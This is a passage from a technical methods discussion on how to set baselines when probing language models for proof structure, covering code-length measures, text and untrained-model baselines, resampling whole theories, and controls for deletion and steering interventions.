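In an invented example, 1,000 statements each have one of three possible depths. Encoding the depths of the first 100 takes 158 bits. If a probe trained on those 100 gives the right depth a probability of 80%, the other 900 take 290 bits, for a total of 448. Another probe gives the right depth a probability of only 40% until it has seen 400 statements, and 80% from then on. Its total is 748 bits, although both probes end up equally good.

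Voita and Titov used a second code as well, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe. The table gives its results for a neural network probe on ELMo, with real parts of speech and with the random tags of a control task:

| What the probe reads | Labels | Accuracy | Code length, thousands of bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input layer | Real | 93.7% | 163 |
| Input layer | Random | 96.3% | 267 |
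| First layer above it | Real | 97.5% | 85 |
| First layer above it | Random | 91.9% | 470 |

On the input layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the code for the random tags was much longer. The real tags had the shorter code in all ten probe designs tested, although accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them. Code length also separated trained from untrained models more clearly than accuracy did. With a different probe, accuracy on parts of speech was 97.8% for a trained ELMo and 95.7% for one with random weights above the input layer, while the online codes were 192,000 and 294,000 bits long.

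For proofs, code length is a good way to detect memorization, but it does little to detect a probe's reliance on surface cues. A probe that uses the word "If" to tell rules from facts needs few examples and a tiny model, so its code is short. A study should therefore also compute the code length for the text baseline's features and compare the two.

Hou and Sachan (2021), in *Bird's Eye*, took a different approach to whole graphs. (Both later worked on the attention study.) They turn each graph into a list of numbers z for every node, chosen so that connected nodes have similar lists, and train a neural network to estimate the mutual information between z and the model's word vectors x. They then place the estimate between two bounds:

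I(r; z) ≤ I(x; z) ≤ I(z; z)

Here r is random noise, so the lower bound is 0. The upper bound is the information that the graph has about itself, which they estimate after adding a little noise to keep it finite. Their score is the position between the bounds:

(I(x; z) − I(r; z)) / (I(z; z) − I(r; z))

This is the headroom formula with noise as the baseline and an estimated ceiling in place of 1. The ceiling helps in comparing different kinds of graphs, since a proof with ten nodes has more to recover than one with two. The noise baseline is too low for judging proof recovery, because activations only need to contain some information about the text to beat it. If the estimator were perfect, any activations that preserve the text would score 100%. Text features would be a more useful baseline than noise.

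Hou and Sachan also used classifiers to rebuild sentence graphs from z, which was computed from those graphs. For grammatical trees, a linear classifier scored 0.56 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, and a network with two hidden layers scored 0.96. They argue that accuracy is unsuitable for whole graphs because there is no principled way to choose a probe's complexity. That conclusion seems too strong if every baseline uses the same range of probes, but a low linear score is clearly poor evidence that a graph is absent.

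### A procedure for comparing a probe with its baselines

The formal measures don't replace exact proof match, but they do suggest how to set up the comparison:

1. State the claim, the metric, the nodes that the decoder receives and the class of cheap predictors.
2. Divide the theories, with all their questions, into training, development and test sets.
3. Choose the layer, the penalty on large weights and the decoder's cut-offs on the development set, then leave them alone.
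4. Give every baseline the same choice of settings and the same amount of training.
5. Combine the baselines into one predictor, and compare the probe with whichever baseline is strongest on the development set.
6. Report the test results by proof depth and by number of distractors.
7. Test the probe on problems where the text baseline fails, and on pairs of theories with nearly the same wording and different proofs.

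Step 3 matters because picking the best of many layers inflates the score. Suppose a probe's true score is 60% at each of 40 layers, and the researcher measures it on 600 proofs. Chance moves each measurement by about 2 points, and the best of 40 independent measurements would average about 64%. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller, but it could still be as large as the gain over a baseline. Hou and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing which of LLaMA's layers to leave out without using the probe's score. Mehrafarin and Konstas reported the middle of three late layers and gave the results for all three in an appendix. If there is too little data for a separate development set, the researcher can use cross-validation and choose the layer again within each training fold.

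*Refit the Probe* (2026) is a good example to follow for step 4. It trained control probes with the same capacity and budget as the real ones, on ten shuffles of the labels and three versions of each model. It compared the control probes with the best guess that uses only an item's position, which is a fairer baseline than uniform guessing. On a nested-bracket task, this baseline was 24.2%, the control probes stayed within one percentage point of it, and the real probes reached 100%.

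Step 5 should combine the baselines because they can succeed on different problems. A text baseline may find some proofs by matching adjectives, while a probe on an untrained model may find others from the mixture of neighbouring words. Counting a proof as explained if either one finds it would overstate what the baselines can do, since nobody could tell in advance which one to trust. Training a single predictor on both the text features and the untrained model's activations avoids this.

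For step 7, it is better to pick the hard problems with one trained copy of the baseline and then score a second, separately trained copy on them alongside the probe. A baseline fails on some problems by bad luck, and it scores zero by construction on any set of its own failures.

To make a pair, a study can exchange two names in the Erin theory, so that F1 becomes "Gary is cold" and F3 becomes "Erin is green". The words are the same and "Erin is white" is still true, but the proof changes from F1 → R1 → R2 → Q to F3 → R4 → Q. A baseline that only matches adjectives draws the same six edges for both versions. A probe that also returns the same graph for both can get at most one of the two proofs right. The study should therefore give credit only when both are correct, so that any predictor that ignores the difference scores 0%.

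### An invented example with 1,000 proofs

In this invented example, the test set has 1,000 problems with one proof each, and all methods start from the whole theory and use the same decoder. The probe recovers 620 proofs exactly. The text baseline recovers 480, including 450 that the probe also recovers. The probe on an untrained model recovers 310.

| | Text baseline right | Text baseline wrong | Total |
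|---|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 450 | 170 | 620 |
| Probe wrong | 30 | 350 | 380 |
| Total | 480 | 520 | 1,000 |

Four figures summarize these results, and they support different claims:

| Figure | Calculation | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match of 62% | 620 / 1,000 | The probe can decode most proofs in this mix of problems |
| Headroom of 45% over the untrained model | (620 − 310) / (1,000 − 310) | Training made the proofs easier for this probe to read, possibly by way of surface cues |
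| Headroom of 27% over the text baseline | (620 − 480) / (1,000 − 480) | The probe does better with the activations than the baseline does with its text features |
| 33% of the proofs that the text baseline misses | 170 / 520 | The activations help with some proofs for which these text features are not enough |

The last two figures differ because the headroom score subtracts the 30 proofs that only the text baseline recovers. A worse probe that recovered 400 proofs, including 100 of the text baseline's 520 failures, would have a headroom score of −15% over that baseline, even though it would recover 19% of the proofs that the baseline misses.

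Some of the 170 may be luck, because two noisy predictors will fail on somewhat different problems. Retraining the text baseline from a different random start helps estimate how many. If the new copy recovers 40 of the 520 proofs, the probe's 170 is still a clear improvement, but about 130 is a fairer estimate of what the activations contribute.

If a predictor trained on both the text features and the untrained activations recovers 510 proofs, the headroom falls from 27% to 22%. Conditional probing would involve training another predictor on the text features and the trained activations. If that predictor recovers 640 proofs, the activations add 160 to the text baseline's 480, slightly more than the 140 that subtraction gives.

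Dividing the same 1,000 proofs by depth shows where the gain comes from:

| Proof depth | Proofs | Probe | Text baseline | Headroom over text | Recovered among the text baseline's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 400 | 350 | 340 | 17% | 25 of 60 |
| 2 to 3 | 350 | 200 | 120 | 35% | 90 of 230 |
| 4 to 5 | 250 | 70 | 20 | 22% | 55 of 230 |

More than half of the probe's successes are proofs with at most one rule, where it recovers only 10 more than the text baseline. A study limited to these problems would report an exact match of 88% and have almost no evidence that the activations add anything. At depths 4 and 5, the probe recovers only 28% of proofs, so it would be wrong to say that long proofs can generally be read from the model. But the text baseline recovers only 8% of them, so the 28% score is stronger evidence that the activations add something than the 88% score is.

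The breakdown by number of distractors should hold proof depth fixed. If deeper proofs tend to come from larger theories, the score may fall with theory size only because the proofs are deeper.

### Resampling whole theories

The probe scores 14 points higher than the text baseline, and a paired test can estimate how much of that lead could be due to the choice of test problems. It uses the difference on each problem, which is +1 for the 170 proofs that only the probe recovers, −1 for the 30 that only the baseline recovers and 0 for the other 800. If the 1,000 problems were independent, the standard error of the average difference would be 1.3 points, and a 95% interval would be about 11 to 17 points.

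As in a permutation test, though, questions about the same theory don't count as independent. Mehrafarin and Konstas kept all hidden states from a question in the same fold for a similar reason. For the interval, the solution is to resample whole theories. Suppose the 1,000 problems come from 50 theories with 20 questions each:

1. Draw 50 theories at random from the 50, allowing repeats. Some theories will appear twice or more, and others not at all.
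2. Keep all 20 questions of every theory drawn, with both methods' results on them.
3. Compute the probe's score minus the baseline's.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

The more similar the results within a theory are, the wider this interval is. If the differences for two questions about the same theory have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 19 × 0.3) = 2.6, and the interval runs from about 7 to 21 points. If all questions about a theory had the same result, it would run from about 2 to 26. Both intervals exclude zero, but they would include it if the lead were only 5 points.

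The same resampling gives intervals for the other figures. The 520 in "170 of 520" changes from sample to sample, so it has to be recounted for each one. Two theories that differ only by exchanged names should count as one unit, because their results are related too.

Resampling the test problems doesn't show how much a score varies between training runs. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) trained a language model to decide when to speak up in a group conversation. Two training objectives gave F1 scores of 0.520 and 0.549, a gap within the variation between random seeds. A proof study should likewise train the probe and its baselines with several random seeds and report the spread of scores.

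### How strong should the text baseline be?

When a baseline leaves out a cue, the model gets credit for whatever that cue adds to the score. The probes in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* detected the format of the problems, so chance would have been far too weak a baseline for them. The same paper found that the model's written reasoning matched the expected mode only 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance, so there was little difference in reasoning for a probe to find. On this view, a baseline should include every cue anyone can think of, because any cue a study omits could explain its result.

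If a baseline is strong enough, no recovery score will be surprising. The path-finding transformer of Brinkmann and colleagues is a useful test case, because researchers know that it chains backward through the list of edges on short paths. A text baseline that chains backward would also find every path, so no probe could beat it, and the comparison would give no evidence of reasoning even in a model whose reasoning algorithm is known.

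Whether a baseline is allowed should probably depend on the operations it uses, regardless of its score. For a claim about multi-step reasoning, the baseline may match words, compare names, notice repeated sentences, count statements and use their order. It may not derive a conclusion and then use it in another rule, because that is the ability being tested. For the Erin problem, this allows matching adjectives and checking names. It rules out discarding dead ends and unsupported rules, which can require following several rules in a row, unless the probe's decoder does the same.

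A proof with one fact and one rule requires little more than matching words and names, so an allowed baseline will usually find it. Even a high probe score on such short proofs can't support a claim about multi-step reasoning.

The line is also hard to enforce if the baseline is a large neural network, which may learn to chain rules even if nobody intended it to. BERT came close to this in experiments by Zhang, Li and colleagues, at least on problems like those in its training data. Using the same family of predictors for the baseline and the probe keeps the comparison fair. Hewitt and colleagues add that the choice of family needs reasons from outside the theory of usable information. For proofs, those reasons come from the claim being tested. Researchers can still report the scores of stronger baselines to show how much deduction is needed to match the probe.

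### From results to claims

The table assumes that a probe trained on shuffled labels scores at the metric's floor. In the table, "beats a baseline" means that the interval for the difference in scores, computed by resampling theories, excludes zero. None of these patterns shows that the model uses the proof to reach its answer, which only an intervention can test.

| Pattern of results | Strongest claim it supports |
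|---|---|
| The probe scores at the metric's floor | This probe can't read the proof from these activations |
| It beats the floor but not the text baseline | The proof is decodable, but no better than from cheap features of the text |
| It scores below the text baseline, but adding the activations to the text features improves the prediction | The activations make something about the proof usable that the text features don't |
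| It beats the text baseline, but an untrained model does as well | The architecture mixes the words in a way that helps the probe, and training adds nothing measurable |
| It beats the combined baseline on edge F1 but not on exact match | Training makes parts of the proof easier to read, with no evidence of an advantage for whole proofs |
| It beats the combined baseline on exact match, but only for proofs with at most one rule | Training makes the relevant fact or rule easier to find, which is no evidence of multi-step reasoning |
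| It also wins on longer proofs, but fails on pairs with nearly the same wording | The activations add something to the tested cues, possibly a cue that nobody tested |
| It wins on longer proofs, on the text baseline's failures and on the pairs | The trained model's activations make multi-step proofs easier to read than the stated predictors can explain, as one would expect if the model had done part of the deduction |

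## Baselines for interventions on the recovered structure

Even if a probe beats every baseline described so far, the model's answers may not depend on the information the probe decodes. Researchers test this by deleting the directions in which the probe finds the proof, switching off attention heads, or pushing the hidden states towards a particular proof, and then checking how the answers change. But almost any large change to a model's activations affects its answers, so these interventions need baselines too.

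### Structure that the model doesn't need

Models can carry information that is useless for their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one version they kept only pairs of sentences in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the judgement. A probe on one of these networks still distinguished past from present in new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. For networks trained on the full dataset, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4% when the network started from random vectors instead.

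A language model could acquire proof structure in a similar way. Keeping track of what follows from what probably helps it predict ordinary text, so it might represent these links even when it answers a given deduction problem by a shortcut.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses a grammatical property to predict words by deleting information about that property. They trained a linear classifier to read the property from BERT's final hidden states, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this until new classifiers did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for always guessing the most common label, but word prediction accuracy was 94.0% before this information was deleted and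 94.2% after. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much deletion harmed word prediction.

Such a null result applies only to the place where the researcher intervened. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters on an arithmetic puzzle in which it combines six numbers to reach a target and backtracks from dead ends. Linear probes could predict whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of the solution. But pushing the activations in the "correct" direction did not consistently improve the answers, whether the direction came from probes, from the difference between the average activations of right and wrong solutions, or even from optimization to make correct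 answers more likely.

### Matching the amount of change

To delete a direction **u** of length 1 from a hidden state **x**, a researcher subtracts the part of **x** that lies along it:

**x′** = **x** − (**u**·**x**)**u**

The simplest baseline deletes as many random directions as the intervention does. Elazar and colleagues used this baseline with BERT. Their largest effect came from deleting information about grammatical relations, which lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 7.1%. That deletion removed 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's hidden states. Deleting 738 random directions lowered accuracy to 12.3%, so most of the drop provides little evidence about grammar.

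Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment. They compared the original method with a more economical one, which deletes one direction per label, pointing from the average of all other hidden states to the average for that label:

| Information deleted | Method | Directions | Word prediction after deletion | After deleting as many random directions |
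|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | Repeated classifiers | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Grammatical relations | Averages | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Fine parts of speech | Repeated classifiers | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Fine parts of speech | Averages | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Coarse parts of speech | Repeated classifiers | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Coarse parts of speech | Averages | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |

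Random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion for two of the three properties with the original method, but almost no damage with the economical method. The smaller drops from targeted deletion with the economical method are therefore much better evidence that BERT uses the information. LEACE, a third method with stronger mathematical guarantees, gave similar results.

But deleting the same number of directions can change the activations by different amounts. If **x** = (10, 1), deleting the first direction removes 99% of its squared length and deleting the second removes 1%. So a probe that reads from high-variance directions will look important compared with random directions, where the activations vary little. One remedy is to add a second baseline that deletes the directions of greatest variance. Another is to delete random directions that remove as much of the squared length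 as the probe's directions do.

Steering adds a vector instead of deleting one, so the matching baseline is to add a random vector of the same norm at the same tokens. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) includes this baseline and matches the norm at each position.

Random interventions can have effects that look like reasoning. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a vector that makes a model backtrack more often, measured by how often it writes "Wait". Random noise also noticeably affected this measure, though clearly less than the vector did. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), random directions produced modest accuracy gains on a few tasks, including MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

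A random vector may still be too easy to beat, because it is unlikely to resemble anything the model normally represents. A push towards a wrong proof is a harder baseline. It uses the same probes and procedure and changes only the target.

### Pruning heads that track size

Hou and colleagues intervened on GPT-2 models fine-tuned to find the k-th smallest of 16 numbers. For each of the 144 attention heads, they averaged the attention that the last token pays to the smallest number, the second smallest and so on. They then computed the entropy of these averages, which is 4 bits if a head attends equally to all 16 ranks and 0 if it attends to only one. A head with low "size entropy" attends to numbers according to their size. They computed a "position entropy" in the same way from the order of the numbers in the list, and pruned heads starting with the lowest entropy of either kind.

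Pruning 10% of the heads by size entropy, or about 14 heads, sharply reduced accuracy. Pruning 40% by position entropy had little effect, and for k = 1 the model remained accurate even with 90% of the heads pruned. Hou and colleagues conclude that the model reasons by following the tree in its attention.

The position heads are a weak baseline. The numbers come in random order, so a head that always attends to the same place can't help find the k-th smallest. Pruning random heads from the same layers would be a better comparison, but Hou and colleagues don't report it.

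Any method for finding the k-th smallest number has to use size. A model that compared the numbers in some other order, without first collecting the k smallest, would also fail without the heads that track size. The result shows that these heads matter, but it is weak evidence that the model carries out the two steps in the tree.

The errors could provide more evidence. If lower layers collect the k smallest numbers and upper layers pick the largest of them, pruning only the upper size heads should produce wrong answers that are still among the k smallest, while pruning the lower ones should produce wrong answers from anywhere in the list.

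Hou and colleagues did not prune heads for deduction. On ProofWriter, they report only correlations between probe scores and accuracy, which theory size could explain. They also changed the input by negating one useless statement per problem. Accuracy fell by around 10% in samples with a height score below 0.7 and rose by about 4% in samples with high scores. This result is also a correlation, because the experiment did not change the structure that the probe reads. Samples with larger theories could have both lower height scores and less robust answers.

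### Deleting the subspace of a tree probe

Dawes and colleagues deleted the directions that their own probes had found. For the task of finding paths in small trees, these are the five directions of the distance probe and the one of the depth probe. They removed them from one layer at every token while the model generated its answer, and looked only at problems that the model had originally solved. They compared the damage with that from four other deletions:

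- six random directions
- the six directions in which hidden states vary most across the written reasoning
- the six in which they vary most at the node numbers
- the entire hidden state

In the 14B reasoning model, deleting the probes' directions lowered accuracy about as much as deleting the six main directions of the written reasoning, and somewhat less than deleting the main directions of the node numbers. Deleting the entire hidden state reduced accuracy to zero.

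The second baseline weakens the claim that the damage came from disrupting the tree structure, since intervening on directions chosen without knowledge of the tree did as much damage. The third baseline may be too strict, because the main directions at the node numbers probably contain much of the tree structure as well as the identity of the nodes.

For GSM8K, Dawes and colleagues emphasize the comparison with random directions. The table gives the share of originally correct answers that each deletion broke, with the number of answers worked out from the percentages:

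| Directions deleted | 14B reasoning model | 14B chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.75% (10 of 364) | 6.23% (19 of 305) |
| Depth probe | 3.02% (11) | 18.36% (56) |
| Distance probe | 5.49% (20) | 33.77% (103) |
| Both probes | 4.40% (16) | 39.02% (119) |

The reasoning model's result could be due to chance. If the random deletion and the distance deletion broke entirely different answers, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would occur by chance about 10% of the time. The difference would be more secure if they broke many of the same answers. Deleting both probes' directions also broke fewer answers than deleting the distance probe's alone, so gaps of a few answers may well be noise. The gap in the chat model is far too large to be noise. Dawes and colleagues suggest that the chat model's computation is more fragile and more concentrated, and they don't take the gap to mean that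 the model represents the structure better.

Both results are confounded by the size of the change to the hidden state. The probes work within the ten directions that hold about 90% of the variance in most layers. Five random directions out of the 5,120 in these models' hidden states contain, on average, about 0.1% of a state's squared length. The probes' directions very likely contain much more, so deleting them would do more damage even if they were unrelated to the steps of the solution.

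Another of the paper's results fits this explanation. When Dawes and colleagues let the probes use 50 directions instead of 10, the probes became more accurate, but deleting what they found changed the model's output much less. A fairer baseline would be to delete random directions from within the same ten. Better still, a researcher could train the probes on shuffled labels and delete the directions they find, so that only the labels differ from the original procedure.

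Looking only at originally correct answers causes another difficulty, because deletion can then only lower the score. Dawes and colleagues avoided this in a test on HiBench, a set of problems about hierarchies. In the subtask of finding the common ancestor of two nodes, the 14B reasoning model had answered 33 of 82 questions correctly:

| Deletion | Still right, of 33 | Newly right, of 49 | Total right, of 82 |
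|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 0 | 33 (40.2%) |
| Probe's directions | 17 (51.5%) | 16 (32.7%) | 33 (40.2%) |
| Random directions | 24 (72.7%) | 11 (22.4%) | 35 (42.7%) |

Accuracy stayed the same because the deletion repaired as many answers as it broke, though the first column alone would suggest that the model depends on the probe's directions. The deletion changed 32 answers between right and wrong, compared with 20 for the random deletion. A larger disturbance with no particular connection to hierarchy would produce the same pattern. Dawes and colleagues call their results outside the tree task exploratory and acknowledge that their design can't rule out all confounding.

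### Steering towards the gold graph

Zhong and colleagues tried to improve the model's answers instead of damaging them. They let Qwen3-4B write the first 384 tokens of its reasoning on a ProofWriter problem and then changed its hidden states in five steps:

1. Find the latest place where the text mentions each statement of the gold proof.
2. Run the depth, distance and link probes on the hidden states at those places in layer 21.
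3. Compute the direction in which a small change would most reduce the probes' errors relative to the gold graph.
4. Take one step in that direction, with a length of at most 0.1% of the length of the selected hidden states.
5. Run the model over the same 384 tokens again with this change, and let it continue from there.

In some runs they repeated the procedure after 1,024 tokens, or after both 1,024 and 2,048. They tested 121 problems that the model had originally answered wrongly and 121 that it had answered correctly, with three random continuations for each. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 363:

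| Steering after | Originally wrong | Originally correct |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 47 (12.9%) | 332 (91.5%) |
| 384 tokens | 63 (17.4%) | 331 (91.2%) |
| 384 and 1,024 | 71 (19.6%) | 336 (92.6%) |
| 384, 1,024 and 2,048 | 73 (20.1%) | 334 (92.0%) |

The row without steering is an important baseline because generation is random, and some failed problems succeed on a second attempt. Comparing the steered runs with the original failures would have attributed all 63 successes to steering instead of 16. Zhong and colleagues report improvements of 34% and 55%, relative to the 47 successes without steering. In absolute terms, steering added 4 to 7 successes per 100 attempts.

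If the 363 attempts were independent, a difference as large as 47 versus 63 would arise by chance about 10% of the time, and one as large as 47 versus 73 about 1% of the time. But attempts at the same problem are not independent, because they share their first 384 tokens, so a proper test would resample whole problems. Three rounds of steering produced consistent gains across the replays, with 9, 8 and 9 more correct answers.

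Something about the intervention therefore probably helps. The published comparison can't tell us what, because its only alternative is no steering at all.

### Random pushes, wrong graphs and supplied answers

Adding a random vector of equal length at the same tokens would show whether the steering direction matters. Any small change can alter a randomly sampled continuation, but if the random vector did only that, accuracy should stay near 47 of 363. It could still raise accuracy if it made the model reconsider, as the noise that encouraged backtracking might. If random vectors also produced about 63 correct answers, the gain from steering would not be evidence that the model uses the proof graph. Researchers should repeat this baseline whenever they repeat the steering, and tune the length of the random vectors in the same way.

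The choice of tokens matters as well. Suppose the model mentions "Erin is cold", "Erin is kind", "Erin is rough" and "Erin is white" while reasoning about whether Erin is white. The procedure changes the hidden states for cold, rough and white but leaves "Erin is kind" alone because it isn't in the gold proof. This selection picks out the relevant statements, whatever the direction of the push. Comparing random pushes at these tokens with random pushes at mentions of distractors would show how much the selection contributes.

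A push towards a wrong graph would test whether the content of the proof matters. The target could keep the three gold statements but reverse their order, so that "Erin is white" leads to "Erin is rough" and then to "Erin is cold". If this push helped as much as the one towards the gold graph, the benefit would come from something the two share, such as making the hidden states at those tokens more distinct.

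The originally correct problems are the best place to test steering with a wrong graph. The model gets 91.5% of them right without steering, so the gold graph can raise accuracy only slightly, but a wrong graph could lower it a lot. If accuracy dropped with the wrong graph but not with a random steering vector of the same length, that would be good evidence that the model uses the order of the statements.

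| Correct answers on originally wrong problems | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Gold graph, wrong graph and random push all help equally | Disturbing the hidden states at these tokens is enough |
| Gold and wrong graphs help equally, random push doesn't | The probes' directions matter, but the proof's content doesn't |
| Only the gold graph helps | The content matters, either because the model uses this structure or because the push supplies the answer |

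The last row needs a further test because the gold graph contains information the model may not have. The final node of the gold proof is the statement that settles the question. Making "Erin is white" look like the conclusion of a proof could reveal to the model that it is provable, which is the answer. Better performance after this intervention therefore doesn't show that the model was already working out the proof.

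Supplying labels can help a model even when nothing has been removed from it. When Elazar and colleagues added the correct grammatical labels to BERT's intact hidden states and retrained its output layer, word prediction improved by 3 to 4 points, though some of that gain may come from the retraining.

There is some reason to doubt that steering simply gives the model the answer, because the procedure reduces the probes' errors without directly optimizing the answer, and it changes the hidden states very little. But such small changes can have large effects, and the probes' target still comes from the gold proof.

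Two variations would help separate these explanations. One steers only the premises and intermediate conclusions, not the final statement. This removes the most direct hint, although steering the remaining statements still gives some information about the right proof. The other uses the graph that the probes predict as the target and steers every statement the model has mentioned. This uses no gold labels at test time, so an improvement over random steering would have to come from information already in the model's activations.

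A more specific test would predict a particular wrong answer. Brinkmann and colleagues did something similar when they swapped attention outputs between trees in their path-finding transformer. For the Erin problem, a researcher could replace the model's internal equivalent of "Erin is rough" with that of "Erin is young", taken from another run. No rule leads from young to white, so a model that uses this step should stop outputting that Erin is white. If the theory also had a rule that young people are quiet, the model should become more likely to output that Erin is quiet. Removing F2, "Erin is kind", from the theory beforehand would prevent the model from deriving "young" by itself.
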